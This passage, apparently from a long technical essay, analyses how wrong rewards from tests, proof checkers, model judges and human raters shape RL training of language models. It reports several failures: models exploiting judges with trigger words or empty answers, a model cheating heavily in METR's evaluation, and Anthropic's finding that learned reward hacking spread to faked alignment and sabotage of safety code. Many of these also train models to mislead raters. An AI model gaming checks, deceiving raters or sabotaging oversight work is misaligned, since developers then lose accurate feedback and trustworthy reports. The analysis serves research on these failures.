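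Rewards labeled wrong can also be partly correct. Zhu and Kang trained on "wrong" answer keys built from a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the original keys were incomplete or the comparison had failed. Even with every key replaced in this way, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 but still did better than a model that had learned nothing. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance collapsed completely when Zhu and Kang used random answers as keys.

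A rise in scores after training is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was right, especially with Qwen models, though this doesn't show that wrong feedback is good for training. A study that claims a policy can learn from poor feedback should include a run with random rewards for comparison.

### When the errors favour one style

Suppose the policy writes 100 pieces of bakery advice, 50 sound and 50 unsound. Seventy-five are in a plain style, of which 45 are sound, and 25 are in a confident style, of which 5 are sound. The rater from the earlier example accepts 20 of the unsound pieces ($a = 0.40$) and rejects 10 of the sound ones ($b = 0.20$).

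If the errors fall at random, the rater accepts 64% of the plain pieces and 48% of the confident ones, so the plain style scores higher, as it should. If the rater makes the same number of errors, but all 20 unsound pieces it accepts are confident and all 10 sound pieces it rejects are plain, it accepts 35 of the 75 plain pieces, or 47%, and every confident one. The table gives the average reward for each style minus the average over all 100 pieces.

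| Verdicts | Plain style | Confident style |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Errors at random | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Same number of errors, concentrated | −0.13 | +0.40 |

Random errors shrink both figures to 0.4 times their true size, which matches the index. Concentrated errors reverse their signs, even though $a$, $b$ and the index are the same as before. Writing every piece confidently now earns the most reward. A policy that does so raises its average reward from 0.60 to 1.00, while its share of sound advice falls from 50% to 20%. The rater then accepts every unsound piece, so its false positive rate rises from 0.40 to 1.00 and its index falls from 0.40 to zero, even though it judges pieces the same way as before.

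More data makes the policy learn the wrong preference more reliably. A small sample might by chance contain a few confident pieces that the rater rejects, which would weaken that preference. With a large sample, the estimate settles on +0.40.

The general formula shows why. Let $g$ be the gradient term for an output, the direction that makes it more probable, and let $e$ be whatever remains of the observed reward after subtracting its expected value given correctness. Then

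$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\, g] = (1-a-b)\,\mathbb{E}[r\, g] + \mathbb{E}[e\, g]$$

The constant $a$ vanishes because $g$ averages zero over the policy's outputs. The last term is zero if the errors are random. If the errors correlate with something the policy can vary, such as a confident tone, the term is a bias, and collecting more samples gives a more precise estimate of the bias but doesn't reduce it. For the confident style in the table, this bias adds 0.52 to the −0.12 that random errors would give. Cai and colleagues find that a similar bias remains in their corrected updates when errors depend on style, and they suggest checking whether superficial features of an output predict the checker's verdict.

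A developer may not notice the problem from the training records. The rater accepted 47% of the plain pieces and all of the confident ones, but the records would look the same if confident advice were always sound. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during training are, in general, not enough to detect the errors that a verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without giving up correct outputs. Their remedy adds audits, in which someone establishes the true verdict on some outputs.

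A weight of 0.25 on the bakery advice would reduce the push towards confidence from +0.40 to +0.10. The push would still be in the wrong direction, so if nothing else opposed it, the policy would end up in the same place about four times more slowly. The audits in Moya and colleagues' proposed remedy help only if their effect outweighs the push from the verifier's reward. Weighting makes that easier. This is a better argument for weighting than the hope that smaller wrong steps are harmless.

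### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested how different feedback errors affect training, using a task where they always knew the true answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers. They set the difficulty so that both models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. Then they built specific errors into the checker and ran 500 training steps with each.

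Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but led to a similar final score. False negatives tied to a format had the same effect, since a policy can stop using the format and keep learning. The most extreme version rejected every answer written in English, which was nearly every answer at the start, yet both models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

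Cai and colleagues got a worse result when the checker's errors depended partly on format, so wrongful rejections may be less harmless than this suggests. Their checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones. After training with it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, down from 20.3% before training. With a correction that assumed a constant error rate, it reached 31.9%. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, so the size of the updates may have caused part of the damage.

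False positives tied to a recognisable feature did lasting harm. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every output, so the policy had nothing left to learn from and its score plateaued at a mediocre level. In another experiment, the checker accepted any output containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@1 (the share of single attempts that are correct) reached 85.6% with an accurate checker, but stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

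The two words led to different behaviour. To earn the reward for "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and did the arithmetic much as before. To earn the reward for "python", it wrote lines of code and then made up a number as their output. Egashira and colleagues capture the difference in a quantity that they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, such as one of these words, it is

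$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

where $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give to the output $y$. If $C(t)$ is positive, outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average, and if it is negative they tend to be worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value usually faded away before the policy could exploit them, though rare ones with a positive value could spread along with correct answers.

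In the bakery example, the confident style makes up a quarter of the outputs and has a conditional advantage of −0.6, so it has both features that led to collapse. To calculate $C(t)$ for a suspected style, a developer would need true verdicts on some of the outputs.

The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the final result of training. When the checker accepted answers somewhat above or below the correct value, training plateaued. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it initially passed fewer wrong answers, but the final result was worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided tolerance probably teaches the policy to err in the accepted direction.

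Training for longer didn't reliably help, but adding accurate feedback did. With the accurate checker used on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued mostly still improved, but later. Preventing collapse required using the accurate checker on every second step. These results come from artificial errors in a simple task, and a real checker is likely to have several weaknesses at once.

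Some evidence suggests that real judges fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe training a policy against a model judge that tended to accept phrases announcing a solution. By the end of training, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". With a different judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to produce empty outputs, which the judge accepted.

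Premise 3 is therefore true of a narrower class of errors than stated. When the policy can learn what triggers wrong acceptances, they do harm that more of the same data can't undo. Wrong rejections usually delay learning, because the policy can try other ways of giving a correct answer. One exception is a checker that rejects every answer on some subject, which gives the policy no way to learn it.

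### Rubric judges in medicine, law and finance

Artificial errors can't show how often real judges make the damaging kind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Northcutt, Guzmán and Athalye, comes closer to showing this by training policies with real judges on tasks that no program can check. The tasks came from HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics.

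The researchers tested 52 models as judges and chose 12. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the 8-billion model on PRBench. Each run used one judge for its rewards, with eight outputs per prompt and 120 prompts per step. Three stronger reference models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained policies on separate tasks. The researchers also measured each training judge's accuracy against the reference models' verdicts.

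The table shows results on the hard HealthBench tasks for some of the judges. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a judge and the references agree on which criteria an answer meets. The values for Youden's index are estimates based on the published precision, recall and accuracy. The last three columns give the final scores of the three Qwen3 models.

| Training judge | F1 | Youden's index | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
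|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A judge that agreed better with the references did not always train a better model. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Gemma 4 26B did, but the models it trained scored lower at all three sizes. When the evaluation mixed hard and easier HealthBench tasks, GPT oss 20B had an F1 of 0.81 and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to a score of 0.37, while Grok 4.20 had an F1 of 0.71 and trained it to 0.46. On the financial tasks, GPT oss 120B had a higher F1 than Qwen3 Next 80B (0.76 against 0.66), but training with it led to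 a lower score (0.38 against 0.45).

Part of the explanation may be that some errors lower a judge's agreement score without affecting GRPO. Suppose none of four pieces of bakery advice includes the question of who would run the first shop, and the judge wrongly marks that criterion as met in all four. With three criteria in the rubric, a third of its verdicts are wrong. But every reward rises by 3/8, and so does the average, so no advantage changes. If the judge made the mistake only on confident advice, fewer verdicts would be wrong, but the advantages would change and training would favor confident advice.

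Very weak judges did harm, especially to smaller models. With LFM2 24B, a judge little better than chance, the two smaller models ended below their starting scores, and the smallest model's average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The 8-billion-parameter model still improved on the hard tasks, from 0.16 to 0.21, but the judge may have contributed little to this, since other Qwen models have improved with random rewards.

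The paper's main finding, that inexpensive judges can give strong results, holds best for the largest of the three models trained. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, 7 of the 11 judges with completed runs left the 1.7-billion-parameter model below its untrained score of 0.29, though some by only a point. For the 8-billion-parameter model, always choosing Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best available judge on average and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. But the researchers chose that judge after seeing the results, so a developer couldn't have known to pick it. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, which requires only prices and measured agreement, achieved 82% of the possible improvement overall and 46% on the mixed HealthBench tasks.

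Qwen3 8B produced the worst result of any judge, although its agreement with the references was respectable. All three models trained with its feedback finished below their starting scores. A preference for its own style might have affected the 8-billion model, which started as a copy of the judge, but the other two weren't copies and also got worse. The researchers didn't determine the cause. Qwen3 8B had returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria in the first trial of judges, which might have mattered, but the study didn't test that.

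The scores warrant caution for several reasons. The references are themselves models, and all three gave the same verdict on only 81.5% of criteria in a sample. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other 84.4% of the time, about as often as the best training judges agreed with the references, so when a judge and a reference disagree, the reference may be wrong. The same three models also graded the final answers, so a policy that learned a style they all overrate would score higher than it should. Answers on PRBench grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000, and the study can't establish whether the extra length was useful.

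The researchers also ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They trained only Qwen3 models and did not test specifically for reward hacking. All four researchers are affiliated with Handshake AI, a data company that could benefit if developers come to see rubric-based training as cheap and reliable.

Agreement still carries some information. Without the runs judged by Qwen3 8B, accuracy accounts for about 65% of the differences in score between judges. With those runs included, the best single measure accounts for only about 10% among the runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who set the weight $w$ by measured agreement would have given Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B the same weight, but the same model finished at 0.34 with Gemma 4 26B as judge and 0.08 with Qwen3 8B.

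## Where tests and formal proofs give wrong feedback

Tests and proof checkers make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit several of these mistakes. Tests and proof checkers are still the strongest case for giving some feedback more weight, and they look much safer than rubric judges, which can have very different effects on training even when they agree equally well with stronger models.

### What an automatic check secures

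A test suite normally returns the same result each time it runs on the same program. Rerunning it takes very little compute, and a confident explanation next to the code doesn't affect the result. A developer who finds a fault in the tests can fix it once and rerun them to correct the results for every stored output, which isn't possible with a panel of raters.

This consistency has small exceptions. SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks built from bug reports in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some of the benchmark's original tests could fail for no good reason, depending on the operating system or Python version.

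A consistent test suite also repeats its mistakes. If no test invoice contains a refund, the suite misses the bug in every program that mishandles refunds, so a low error rate for the suite is less reassuring than the same rate for a checker that errs at random.

### Right answers in the wrong form

The 38% figure in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes something narrower than the finding often quoted from it, which is that a program matching mathematical answers against a key wrongly rejects 38% of them.

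In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. Prime Verifier, a common matching program, marked 226,000 of the properly formatted answers as wrong. Two language models then reviewed these answers, and both judged the same 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake.

The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The paper's abstract applies the figure to all the model's responses, but the 87,000 mistaken rejections make up less than 9% of the more than one million responses. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the program rejects, was about 10% if the program correctly accepted nearly all the other responses. With few false positives, that would put Youden's index near 0.9, well above the 0.6 or 0.7 of the better rubric judges.

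Most of the mistaken rejections came from differences in wording, when the key or the answer contained ordinary language. Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause, for example when the key had an interval and the answer had an inequality. Among problems from a collection of Chinese school exercises, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

The false negative rate was higher on hard problems during training. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 difficult questions and found that about 20% of outputs were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight attempts wrong on half of the questions, while the reviewing models did so on only 35%. On the other 15% of questions, GRPO had nothing to learn from even though the policy had succeeded at least once.

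Adding a small model to re-examine the rejected answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 58.6% to 68.7% on 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to match. On ordinary benchmarks, its score rose one point on MATH and fell about one point on AMC, another set of competition problems. These small changes fit the earlier finding that wrongful rejections mostly delay learning.

Matching programs do worse outside mathematics. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested one called Math-Verify on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. It gave the right verdict on 83.6% of numerical answers but on only 8.6% of answers in words. The 8.6% figure is doubtful, because a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. It probably depends on how the study counted answers that the program couldn't read. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average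 of 66.95% for the same program on the same benchmark, compared with 45.9% in *VerifyBench*. In both studies, the best language models score about 95%, so developers are tempted to replace the matching program with a model.

### Judges that accept empty answers

A model judge that compares an answer with a key can recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, but it can also make mistakes that no matching program would make. Cai and colleagues cite false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that start with "Let's solve this problem step by step". Both numbers come from Zhao and colleagues, but neither is the rate for that phrase.

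Zhao and colleagues gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, such as a single space, a colon, the word "Solution" or a phrase introducing step-by-step reasoning with nothing after it. Their text says GPT-4o accepted "up to 35%" of responses containing only punctuation, but the closest value in their results, 35.9%, is for a blank space on school arithmetic. GPT-4o accepted a colon on 24.4% of the same problems. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems. Across five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted the step-by-step phrase between 15.3% and 53.6% of the time, and General-Verifier never accepted it more than 4% of the time.

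The table shows false positive rates on MATH for some of the judges. The last column gives each judge's agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers from all five sets, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Blank space | Step-by-step phrase | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.4% | 70.0% | 0.81 |
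| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 86.1% | 0.88 |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 3.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 42.6% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted most of the empty responses. Ordinary answers don't expose this weakness because they are never empty, but a policy in training will produce empty responses if they are rewarded. The study began when a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B as judge collapsed into empty responses of fewer than 30 tokens. Giving the judge's feedback a high weight because of its agreement score would have made that collapse more likely.

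Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote didn't reliably help. On school arithmetic, it raised a smaller Qwen judge's average false positive rate from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better in mathematics, where it cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. When the prompt includes the question, the judge may be solving the problem and approving the key, while largely ignoring the response.

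The last judge in the table shows that developers can repair a known weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 160,000 ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution and were labelled as wrong. The repair also worked on empty responses that were not in the training data. It doesn't cover wrong answers that contain real work, which are harder for every judge. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 answers on which strong judges had disagreed, and the best model they tested was right on 72.6% of them. Since 709 of the answers were wrong, a checker that rejected everything would have been right on 70.9%.

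### Tests that reject good programs and pass bad ones

OpenAI audited two well-known sets of programming tasks in 2026. Both take real changes to public software projects and use those projects' tests, hidden from the model, to decide whether the model's change is correct.

The first audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human experts had already screened for faulty tests. The auditors looked at the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because the auditors had picked tasks that a strong model tended to fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be about 16%.

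In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. For example, one suite imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed from its index of coding agents. OpenAI has some interest in blaming the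 tests for its models' failures, but the examples it published are easy to verify.

Most of this evidence concerns correct programs that tests reject. Tests can also check too little and let incomplete programs pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Both figures are probably too low, because the first audit began with tasks that a model had failed and the filter in the second relied partly on records of failures. These methods are poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, which are the tests most likely to do lasting harm in training.

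Some false passes can be inferred from overall scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, so these models must have passed some that the auditors considered broken, amounting to at least 7.7% of the set. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, and luck or memory could explain others. In the first audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the software release that had introduced a detail the task left unstated.

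These figures are shares of faulty tasks, not of wrong verdicts, and a faulty test can still give the right verdict on many programs. The figures also come from benchmarks rather than training sets. But developers can build training tasks from project histories in the same way, and few training tasks will have been screened by three experts, as every task in SWE-bench Verified was.

### What a proof checker leaves open

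A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem of choosing test cases, and unless the checker has a bug, a policy can't get a false theorem accepted by writing persuasively. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one.

Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that if two positive whole numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 21, their squares add up to 58. The numbers are 3 and 7, so the claim is true. If someone translating the problem into Lean miswrites the product as 12, no positive whole numbers meet both conditions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean will accept a proof that the squares add up to 58, or to any other number. The policy can then earn full reward by showing that the conditions contradict each other, without proving the textbook's claim.

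Changing a single symbol can also make a formal statement too easy to prove. For example, "For every number there is a larger prime" means that the primes never end. If "every" is changed to "some", the proof only has to note that the prime 2 is larger than 1.

Other mistranslations make a true statement impossible to prove. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The equation $(a - b) + b = a$ is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean's natural numbers it fails for $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, where the left side is 5. Every proof attempt then fails, so all the advantages are zero, and the problem wastes computing time without pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

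Such mistakes are common even in widely used material. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half the problems in a standard benchmark of competition problems. Many such discrepancies are harmless or only make a problem easier. But training needs far more statements than a benchmark does, and when language models translate them in bulk, people can read only a small sample.

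The harm from a mistranslation depends on who writes the formal statement. If the developer supplies it, a policy that proves the wrong theorem has still written a valid proof, and what it learns about proving is mostly sound. If the policy writes the statement itself, it can raise its reward by choosing statements that are easier to prove. A person or a model then has to judge whether each translation is faithful. If a model does this, the reward for the whole task is only as reliable as that model's judgments.

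Recent research mathematics shows both the value of formal proof and this remaining gap. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems. It acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August, the company announced results on ten open problems, this time with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean. The model that found the arguments also formalised them, according to the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

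Experts can therefore leave the individual steps to Lean and concentrate on whether the theorems and definitions in the files match the claims in the 249-page manuscript. This is much less work, but Lean can't do it for them. OpenAI's larger release of October 2026 contained some results with Lean proofs and others without, so readers had to apply different standards within the same release. This difference would be a good reason to weight the two kinds of results differently in a training run that mixed them.

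### Passing without doing the task

The errors described so far exist before training starts, but a policy can also learn to exploit them during training, which is called reward hacking. In programming tasks, the policy may be able to tamper with the computer that runs the tests, so it can exploit more than the wording of an answer.

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much cheating can distort test results. METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' abilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with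 the same set-up.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. The magazine R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes data on several of the longest tasks, which provide much of the information, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR also depended on OpenAI for access, including access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

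The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both are based on the same attempts. METR could produce separate estimates only because it looked beyond the test results for signs of cheating. A training run that relies on test results alone scores attempts as in the last row, giving every undetected cheat the full reward.

The effects may spread beyond programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to feign agreement with its developers' aims, though the training had rewarded neither. When asked to work on code for a safety research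 project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers deliberately made cheating likely, so the study can't show how often this happens in normal training, but it does show that the damage from wrong passes can spread to tasks where the feedback was accurate. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but much of the problem remained when it worked as an agent. More varied RLHF helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. So the wider harm seems to come more from learning to do something forbidden than from the wrong reward itself.

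### What a high weight amplifies

A weight multiplies the whole update, including the part that comes from errors. GRPO makes this worse on hard tasks. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a task that it can't yet solve, and seven fail. The eighth is also wrong, but it passes because the tests miss its fault. That program gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. An accurate checker would have rejected all eight and the policy would have learned nothing from the task, so the entire update comes from the error. A weight of $w = 0.25$ would reduce the wrong program's advantage to +0.66, but it gets the full +2.65 because it counts as a checkable output.

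Overly strict tests add to the danger of rewarding false passes. If a test suite requires a function name that the description doesn't mention, even a policy that can do the task will usually fail. The only outputs left to reward are lucky guesses, remembered solutions and cheats. So a false pass can get the highest reward in the group because of a fault that looks harmless, since it only rejects correct work.

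A high weight on answer matching also favours problems whose answers are easy to match. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of 5,000 questions, using the same matching program for both, and tested it on problems whose answers are hard to match. It scored 53.0% after training on the set with simple, mostly numerical answers and 58.6% after training on the set with more varied answers. The sets also differed in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

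Premise 2, that feedback on checkable outputs is more often right, is most secure for formal proofs of statements that a person has read, and fairly secure for matching numerical answers. It is much less secure for tests that nobody has audited, and it is false for a judge that accepts a blank page. People would commonly call all four "verifiable rewards". If a developer gave them all the same high weight because of that label, the unaudited tests and the faulty judge would influence the policy as much as the proof checker does.

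## Outputs that human raters cannot readily check

Several experiments suggest that human raters are often less accurate than unaudited tests, a fairly low standard, when they judge hard outputs such as the bakery advice. The experiments also suggest that RLHF can lower raters' accuracy further. If raters were as accurate as the tests, a developer would have little reason to give their feedback less weight.

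### Why ratings go wrong

Suppose a rater has three minutes to judge a model's plan for expanding a bakery from one shop to ten. That isn't long enough to check the arithmetic. The rater may never have run a shop, and so may not notice that the plan leaves out the managers' wages. The rater also can't tell whether the model looked up the rent it quotes or invented it. Nobody will know for years how the plan turned out.

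*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists limited time, incomplete information, lack of expertise and cognitive bias as known causes of human evaluators' mistakes. Its own experiments concern results that arrive after the rating.

Raters who can't check the substance of an answer still have to judge it, and they tend to rely on what they can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. It also describes a model that Singhal and colleagues trained against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The trained model's answers grew longer and their quality fell.

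*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models that had learned such preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

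*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that four kinds of misleading language became more common on its Marketplace benchmark after RLHF: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The share of the model's answers that got the top rating of 5 also rose sharply, to more than 80%. These are systematic errors, because a policy can learn to write at length, agree and sound confident.

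### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem, which tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to convince raters without making it better at the task, even when nobody intends this. They needed tasks that had known answers but that raters would struggle to check in the time available.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The policy chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. A rater with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, so reading one in full in that time would have required around 1,250 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. In the second task, APPS, the policy wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.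 A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

The QuALITY raters were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the APPS raters were 10 students of computing or electronics. The researchers had hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, then dropped those who did badly in a training round, for instance by agreeing with every argument. They also paid raters more for correct verdicts. So these raters were probably more careful than many who supply feedback for real training.

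The experiment involves three rewards:

- The true reward is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- The human reward is the verdict of a rater working against the clock.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human one, and is the only one of the three that the policy learned from.

The raters' verdicts therefore measured whether habits learned against the substitute also worked on people.

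For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments, made without a time limit in an earlier study by Khan and colleagues. A general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For APPS, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This was a fair imitation of raters in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as different raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The raters' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49.

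The researchers trained two small models with PPO, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. Raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

| Training reward | Human approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
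| QuALITY, general | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

After training with the task-specific reward, the QuALITY raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two answers. If half of the outputs had been correct, Youden's index, calculated from the error rates in the table, would have fallen from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward, from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one, and from 0.37 to 0.09 for the programs. Even the figures from before training are lower than those of most of the rubric judges tested on medical answers. A reward model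 trained on new verdicts with an index of −0.17 would push the policy towards wrong answers.

The reward for the programs used two tests, which checked a program about as thoroughly as a hurried rater would. Training on this reward led the policy to produce programs that deceive hurried raters, even though many developers would call the reward verifiable.

### How the outputs misled people

On QuALITY, both the original and the trained model invented evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model made up quotations and statistics that supported its answer. The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

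The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of a rater's three to five tests. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, so a rater who had learned to spot those mistakes would have had fewer signs that a program was wrong.

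Wen and colleagues considered several other explanations. A few gullible raters couldn't account for the result, because the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three cases. Raters didn't make less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused most of the harm. Despite the gain in correctness, raters' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On QuALITY they often said they were unsure, because training had improved the answers but not the arguments for them. A developer who relied on their ratings would therefore have preferred the models that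 had learned to mislead.

The experiment is old and narrow. It used two 7-billion-parameter models, two tasks and one level of rater skill, and the programming result is based on ten people (p = 0.049). It does not seem to have been repeated directly with newer models. Newer models should produce fewer wrong outputs, but they would presumably also give better arguments for the ones that remain.

### Confidence as a weight

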